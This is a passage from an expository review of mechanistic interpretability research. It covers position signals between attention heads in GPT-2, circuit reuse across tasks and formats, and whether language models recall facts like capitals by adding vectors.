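The repair experiment doesn't show what the signal between the two kinds of head looks like. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) searched for it in the weights of GPT-2 Small.

The residual stream in this model has 768 dimensions, but each head can write to only 64 of them. The researchers split a head's output matrix *W* into 64 simple matrices with a standard technique, the singular value decomposition:

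*W* = Σ *sᵢ* (*uᵢ* ⊗ *vᵢ*)

Each term reads one input direction, *uᵢ*, and writes to one output direction, *vᵢ*, with strength *sᵢ*. The researchers measured how well each term matches the matrix that controls a mover head's attention, using a composition score, ‖*W*₁*W*₂‖ / (‖*W*₁‖ ‖*W*₂‖). The score is high if the second matrix reads the directions that the first writes to.

Scores for whole matrices were too noisy to be useful, but once the matrices were split into terms, one or two terms usually stood out. In inhibition head 8.6, the highest-scoring term was five standard deviations above the average for that head. Deleting the highest-scoring term from an inhibition head usually reduced the mover head's preference for attending to the right name by 7–14%.

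The signal encoded a name's position. When the researchers replaced the output of head 8.10 with a vector along its main direction, a large negative value made the mover head attend less to the first name, and a large positive value made it attend less to the second, whatever the names were. Pavlick had conceded in 2023 that nobody had shown variable binding inside a network, and a signal that means "the first name", regardless of which name that is, looks like a simple part of it.

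However, it is only part of the mechanism. Swapping the signal between paired sentences removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the original answer but changed the answer in only 35% of cases.

The researchers also tried longer lists. In their Laundry List task, a prompt names several things to buy, then repeats all but one, and the model must supply the missing item. They varied three inhibition directions together and found that different regions of this three-dimensional space made the mover head attend to different list positions. With around nine or ten items, the regions became small and fragmented, which may help explain why the model does badly on long lists.

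When the researchers set the signal to the region for the correct item, accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, it reached about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieves with four. As in the repair experiment, the researchers supplied information about the answer, so the gain shows that this signal can control retrieval. It doesn't show that the model could have found the right position itself. They also found an inhibition head in another small model, Pythia-160m, that affects a mover head mainly through one direction, so the mechanism isn't unique to GPT-2.

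### Reuse across prompts and formats

A milder test of reuse is to keep the task and change the wording. The IOI circuit is usually described as eliminating the repeated name and outputting the other, so it should fail if both names occur twice. In one such prompt, John and Mary go to the store, Mary is happy, and the model has to complete "John gave a drink to". GPT-2 Small still ranks "Mary" above "John" about 89% of the time. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that the model uses all 26 components of the original circuit and adds only a few connections. The original connections make up 92% of the new circuit, or 85% if "Mary" occurs three times.

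Their study also exposed a problem with testing circuits in isolation. On the new sentences, the original circuit alone did better than the full model. To isolate the circuit, the researchers had blocked every route outside it. This left the second "John" as the only name that could reach the duplicate token heads, which effectively marked it as the name to avoid.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues, including Pavlick, studied this question in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They looked for heads whose output, translated into words, describes the task. For a question about Japan's capital, the output of one such head translates to "cities". On average, 73% of these heads for a given task were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or a few examples. Inserting the heads' average output into a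 bare prompt like "Japan:" had a similar effect on accuracy whether that output came from prompts with instructions or prompts with examples.

Attention heads found with artificial inputs can also matter for ordinary sentences. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) identified eight heads in Pythia-410M using only strings of repeated symbols. Removing these heads lowered accuracy on a task about conflicting written reports by 8.2 percentage points, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8.

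Reuse is more limited in arithmetic. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with up to 32 billion parameters on sums written in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English words, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. For each format, the researchers defined the circuit as the 1% of FFN neurons that contributed most. On average, 14.5% of the neurons in either the digit or the English circuit were in both. The overlap with the digit circuit was 7.8% for Spanish and 6.9% for Italian. Random sets would overlap by about 0.5%, so the circuits share more neurons than chance would predict, but most of each circuit is specific to its format.

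The overlap seems to matter for performance. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), though the trend in Italian was not statistically significant. When a model barely used its digit circuit on a problem written in words, it almost always got the answer wrong. It did better when it used the circuit, but still often failed.

The neurons most important to a task may be the ones that models reuse. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that symbolic sums, code and word problems share a small core of important neurons, and that the less important a neuron is, the more specific it is to one format.

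Language models seem to use separate components for some tasks that people might group together. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared circuits in five models of up to 8 billion parameters. The circuits for sums in digits and in number words were relatively similar, but those for arithmetic and grammar were largely separate. Finding the part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first and finding the head word of a phrase both require a model to work out how parts group together, yet the circuit for one task could not perform the other. The researchers caution that circuits with few connections in common can sometimes still perform each other's tasks, perhaps because a few shared connections account for much of the performance.

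### When shared components are not shared computations

High overlap can also mislead, since two circuits may share a component that the model needs for every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on six tasks in five models by comparing the damage to a task from removing its own circuit with the damage from removing another task's. With circuits made of whole heads and FFNs, the difference was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the method used to find the circuits. Even the circuits for addition and science questions overlapped heavily.

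This is the most serious challenge to the 78% figure, though it does not apply directly. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were FFNs, which the Pavlick lab left out of its count. The low overlap with Greater Than also suggests that the IOI heads aren't needed for every task. But the lab did not test whether removing the 25 shared heads would damage unrelated tasks.

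Building circuits from smaller units doesn't solve the problem. When Li and Subramani built them from individual neurons, removing a task's own circuit did 27 to 29 points more damage than removing another task's. But the neurons varied so much between examples that those found in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. The circuits also depend heavily on the method used to find them. Two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by just 23%, while one method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by an average of 56%.

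Different models may also solve the same task in different ways. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) removed groups of heads from three models with about a billion active parameters each. IOI performance depended most on previous token heads in one model, inhibition heads in another and mover heads in the third. These results need checking, because Xu also reports that GPT-2 Small ranks the right name above the wrong one only 57% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with its strong performance in the experiments by Nainani and colleagues.

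Even within one model, the same head can do different things. The Llama head that yields "cities" for capitals yields "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, studied such changes in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B. Their prompts listed which arrows connected three points and asked about one arrow. Adding a vector to an early layer made the models answer about a different arrow, although the written question stayed the same. The same heads then responded to different facts, and their effect on later heads changed.

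To measure that second change, the researchers predicted how a later head would respond to a change in an earlier one. The prediction error was 53.6% lower in Gemma, but only 5.0% lower in Qwen, when they used the relationship measured for the current task instead of an average over both tasks.

Some of this variation is compatible with reuse. Copying a name in one task and a colour in another is naturally described as the same operation by a mover head. The heads in Gemma and Qwen might also read whichever fact the question requires. But if a head's effect on the rest of the network also depends on the task, as it clearly does in Gemma, finding the head in two circuits is not enough to show that it has the same function in both.

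## Case three: does a language model recall facts by adding vectors?

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) argue that a language model gets from a country to its capital partly by adding a vector, and that the same vector works for other countries. To test whether feedforward networks (FFNs) do the same job in different contexts, they took an FFN's output from one prompt, inserted it into an unrelated prompt and checked whether it had the same effect there.

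The title refers to word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. Subtracting the vector for "Greece" from the one for "Athens" and adding the one for "China" gives a result close to the vector for "Beijing", because the difference between a capital's vector and its country's is roughly the same across countries. Such analogies worked for some relations and failed for others, and researchers disagreed about why. In a language model, a word's vector also depends on its context and passes through many layers that do more than add vectors, so the same arithmetic might well not have worked.

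### From "Poland" to "Warsaw"

The researchers first used early decoding, also known as the logit lens. At its last step, a transformer multiplies the residual stream *x* by a matrix *E* to score every token, then turns the scores into probabilities with softmax(*Ex*). Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, a researcher can apply this step after any layer and see which token is most probable at that point.

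In one example, GPT-2 Medium receives a question about the capital of Somalia with its answer, followed by a question about the capital of Poland. Early decoding gives nonsense for layers 0 to 11, "Poland" as the top word for layers 15 to 18, and "Warsaw" from layer 19 to the end. Merullo and colleagues call the three stages argument formation, function application and saturation, as if the model first loaded *x* and then computed get_capital(*x*). The switch from the argument to the answer usually happens when an FFN adds its output, about two thirds of the way through the model.

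The researchers found similar stages in most of the models they tested, from the smallest GPT-2 to BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. The pattern is clearer in larger models, but that may be partly an artefact. The researchers took one reading per layer, so a model with few layers could finish the first stage between two readings.

Early decoding can't show everything the model has at a given layer, though, because it misses information that doesn't raise the score of any particular word. The researchers had to intervene in the model to find out what the FFN contributes.

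### Moving the step to a new prompt

An FFN adds an output vector, *o*, to the residual stream. Merullo and colleagues saved the output vector from layer 19 of the Poland prompt, where "Warsaw" became the top prediction. They then gave the model a meaningless prompt, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which the unaltered model continues with "China". They replaced the outputs of the FFNs in the last six layers, 18 to 23, with the saved vector. This should make "Warsaw" more likely if the vector encodes only that word, or "Beijing" more likely if it encodes the step from a country to its capital.

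A toy example shows how this could work. Suppose the first two coordinates of a vector identify the country, and the third is −1 for a country and 1 for a capital:

- Poland = (1, 0, −1) and Warsaw = (1, 0, 1)
- China = (0, 1, −1) and Beijing = (0, 1, 1)

The difference between Warsaw and Poland is (0, 0, 2), and adding it to China gives exactly Beijing. The model scores each word by multiplying its coordinates by those of the residual stream and summing the products. If the residual stream starts out as China, the scores are:

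| Word | Before | After adding (0, 0, 2) | After adding (0, 0, 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Poland | 1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Beijing | 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Warsaw | −1 | 1 | −0.25 |

The full vector makes Beijing win. A weaker push in the same direction lifts Beijing from third place to second but leaves China first. Both outcomes occurred in the real experiment:

| Task | Target became the top word | Average rank of target | No real effect |
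|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 21.3% | about 10th to 3rd | 37% |
| Uppercasing | 53.5% | from about 5th, rising almost every time | 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | about 7th to 3rd | 19% |

The vectors also worked on inputs of a different kind, raising the capitals of US states from about 17th to 4th and irregular past tenses from 6th to 3rd.

These ranks come from averages of 1/rank, which weight first places heavily. A rough calculation suggests that when the target didn't rank first, it was typically sixth or seventh for world capitals and third or fourth for the past tense. So the capitals vector tends to work either well or hardly at all, while the past-tense vector usually brings the right form near the top but not to first place.

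Merullo and colleagues suspect that the capitals vector often failed because GPT-2 Medium only weakly associates some rarely mentioned countries with their capitals. Only 20% of US states were unaffected by the vector, which fits this explanation. In another kind of error, the model gave Vienna as the capital of Armenia. The vector seems to make capital cities in general more likely, with the rest of the residual stream determining which one the model gives.

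Two further experiments strengthen the case. When asked for a capital without a solved example, GPT-2 Medium tended to begin a full sentence and gave the capital immediately only 5.6% of the time. Inserting the capitals vector raised this to 33.0%. In the other experiment, adding the uppercasing vector capitalised a word, and subtracting it put the word in lower case.

The results carried over only partly to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Uppercasing worked very well, but the effects on capital cities and past tenses were weak. The researchers had chosen the vectors and layers for GPT-2 Medium by hand, so better choices might improve the GPT-J results.

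### Why the relation should be one-to-one

Argentina and Mexico share an official language. If adding a vector *v* to either country's vector gave exactly the vector for "Spanish", then Argentina + *v* = Mexico + *v*, and the two countries would need identical vectors. In the toy example, adding (0, 0, 2) moves Poland and China by the same amount, so it can't bring them together. The right word only has to score highest, however, so addition could still work approximately if the inputs are already close together.

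Merullo and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by applying early decoding to six more tasks. Three of these were naming an animal's category, a person's nationality and a country's language, where several inputs can share an answer. On these three tasks, the input word never rose noticeably in the middle layers. GPT-2 Medium still answered 73.2% of the nationality questions and 71.2% of the language questions correctly, so it must have another way of finding the answers.

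The other three tasks were one-to-one. The pattern appeared for adding "un-" to adjectives and for third-person verbs, even though the model got only 12.0% and 22.4% of these right. It was mostly absent for noun plurals. A one-to-one relation therefore seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses the mechanism.

### Recalling an answer and copying it

If late FFNs retrieve information that isn't in the prompt, removing them should hurt abstractive tasks, where the model must recall the answer from training, more than extractive tasks, where the answer is already in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues built both versions from the Colored Objects task of Case two, using prompts that differ by one character. In the abstractive version, the text of the solved example has "silver" but the answer given is "Silver", so the model must turn "brown" into "Brown". In the extractive version,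 the example answer is "silver", so the model can copy "brown".

The researchers then removed FFNs, starting with the last layer and working backwards. Removing 24 FFNs from BLOOM, with 39 billion parameters between them, lowered accuracy by 17 points on the extractive version and by 73 points, to 1%, on the abstractive version. All six models showed the same trend here and on a similar pair of tasks about capitals.

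This is only half of a double dissociation, because there is no counterpart experiment that damages copying and spares recall. The abstractive version may be more fragile simply because it is harder. But one fixed vector, the uppercasing vector, can do much of what the FFNs contribute to this task. Removing the FFNs in the last third of GPT-2 Medium cut accuracy on the abstractive version from 41% to 4.5%, and putting the vector in their place raised it to 29.5%.

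### Is "implement" the right word?

The meaningless prompt is a demanding test because it pushes the model towards "China", and "Beijing" has to outrank every other token in the vocabulary. A rise from tenth place to third is still a causal effect, even when the target doesn't rank first.

However, "implement" suggests that the model finds the answer by adding a fixed vector, and the experiments don't establish that. An FFN computes its output from the residual stream, so it may produce a somewhat different vector for each country. Poland's vector works for some other countries, which shows that their vectors have something in common, but it fails for others, so part of each vector may be specific to its country. Inserting the vector at a single layer also wasn't enough to make the target the model's top prediction.

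The word seems fair for uppercasing, where the target won more than half the time and the result held in GPT-J. For capitals and past tenses, the evidence supports only that adding a vector is one step in the process. In their abstract, the researchers write more carefully that models "sometimes" use such a mechanism.

### A rival account of recall

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues locate the crucial step earlier and at a different position. They studied GPT-J and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple".

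In their account, early FFNs first add many related facts at the subject's last token. Early decoding at the end of "Iron Man" gives words like "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark". Removing early FFNs reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while removing attention reduced it by less than 30%. Information about the relation ("is owned by") then reaches the last position of the prompt. Finally, attention heads at that position extract the relevant fact from the subject.

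Geva and colleagues found that attention's output had the final answer as its top word at one or more layers in 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for FFNs. So in their account, "Warsaw" is available at the position of "Poland" before attention moves it. In the vector arithmetic account, attention moves "Poland" itself, and a late FFN turns it into "Warsaw".

The Pavlick lab's own circuit reuse paper supports Geva and colleagues. In it, Merullo and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Medium completes "The capital of France is". FFNs in layers 0 to 14 build up information at "France", and seven later heads attend to that position and promote the capital. The vector arithmetic experiments used the same model and the same kind of fact, but the mechanism here appears to be different.

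Merullo and colleagues suggest that both mechanisms may rely on heads that copy from the subject's position. If early layers have already added the capital to the subject's representation, these heads can copy the capital. If not, they copy the plain word "Poland", and a later FFN has to convert it to "Warsaw". This is plausible, but the researchers offer it as speculation. The circuit analysis also used a different prompt format and only 47 countries, so it can't show why the model uses one mechanism or the other.

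Work on newer models supports part of each account. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) tested four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters by copying the residual stream at the last position from one prompt to another. When the source prompt was about the language of Japan and the target prompt was about the capital of France, copying at the most effective middle layer usually made the models answer "French". Results of this kind occurred in 79–86% of cases, while the models gave the source's own answer ("Japanese") in at most 11%. The copying evidently transferred the relation without its country, a separation that the function-and-argument picture requires.

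But the order looks different, because the relation began to control the last position 10 to 16 layers before the country did, as Geva and colleagues would expect. This doesn't rule out the sequence from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The relation could already be in the residual stream without raising any word's score, in which case early decoding would miss it.

The answer may vary by model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early FFNs matter most in GPT-type models and attention matters more in Qwen-type models. Popovič and Färber review earlier research in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) and describe recall as several mechanisms whose contributions add up.

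### Vectors that trigger a function

Some vectors can make a model perform tasks that addition alone cannot do. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts containing ten examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They averaged the outputs of the most influential attention heads over many such prompts and summed the averages into a "function vector". Adding this vector to the residual stream on prompts without examples raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only inputs that the models answer correctly when given ten examples.

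Opposites show why function vectors can't work by simple addition. If adding *v* turned "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", adding it twice would lead back to "big", so *v* would have to be zero. Function vectors also work best in early and middle layers and have almost no effect in late ones, where Merullo's output vectors work best. Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector specifies which operation later layers carry out. An output vector seems closer to the operation itself.

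Adding and subtracting function vectors can sometimes produce a vector for a new task. For a list of countries, the researchers took the vector for "copy the last item", added the one for "give the capital of the first item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The result made GPT-J name the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when given ten examples of the task. The same method rarely worked for opposites (7%) or French translations (6%). *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to make Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples.

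Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* that a simplified transformer can learn to recall facts by adding a task vector. It learned to do this when trained on questions and answers, but memorised irrelevant details when trained on bare word pairs. The proof assumes that the words already have a geometry much like the toy example's, in which an answer is roughly the question word plus a task vector. It therefore explains how training could find the addition, but not why real words would have this geometry.

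### Which relations are linear?

Researchers have also tested a more flexible formula, *o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*, where *s* is the subject's vector, *o* here is the model's final vector for the answer, *W* is a matrix and *b* is a fixed vector. Plain addition is the special case in which *W* leaves *s* unchanged. Other matrices can remove the difference between the vectors for Argentina and Mexico, so the formula can handle relations where several subjects share an answer.

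In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) fitted the formula to 24 relations and used it to edit subjects' vectors, for example to make a model answer that Miles Davis played the guitar. The edits' success correlated strongly (0.82) with how often subjects and answers appeared together in the training data. Edits worked almost perfectly once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. This supports the earlier suspicion that the capitals vector failed on rarely mentioned countries.

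Yet OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the edits worked in only 44% of cases and the pairs had appeared together just 21 times on average. The model must recall some of these facts in a way that the formula doesn't capture. The fit also depends on the model. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) predicted models' answers about a sentence's tense from the sentence's vector alone. Their linear predictions matched Llama-3.1-8B's answers much more closely than Gemma-2-2B's.

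Vector arithmetic also works better once irrelevant information is filtered out. A word's vector in a language model encodes its spelling and grammar as well as its meaning. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the weights of 80 attention heads that copy meanings to extract the semantic part of the vectors in Llama-2-7b. They then tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. Accuracy was 80% with the semantic part alone and 47% with the unfiltered vectors. Using heads that copy exact tokens instead worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

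The 80% isn't comparable with the 21.3% for capitals in GPT-2 Medium. Feucht and colleagues looked for the nearest word among those in the task's dataset, so far fewer words could be chosen instead of "Beijing". They also did the arithmetic outside the model, so the result shows that the vectors have the right geometry but not that the model uses it to recall facts.

Adding vectors can also make a model select a fact stated in the prompt, a setting in which Merullo and colleagues found no sign of their mechanism. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) describes vectors that shift a model's answer to a fact mentioned at a different point in the prompt. They selected the intended fact in 72% of cases in a Qwen model, 47% in a Gemma model and 18% in a Llama model. Vectors taken from a different relation worked almost as well (70%, 46% and 16%). The vectors evidently encode the order in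 which the prompt mentions the facts, much like the position signal in Case two, while other parts of the model handle the relation.
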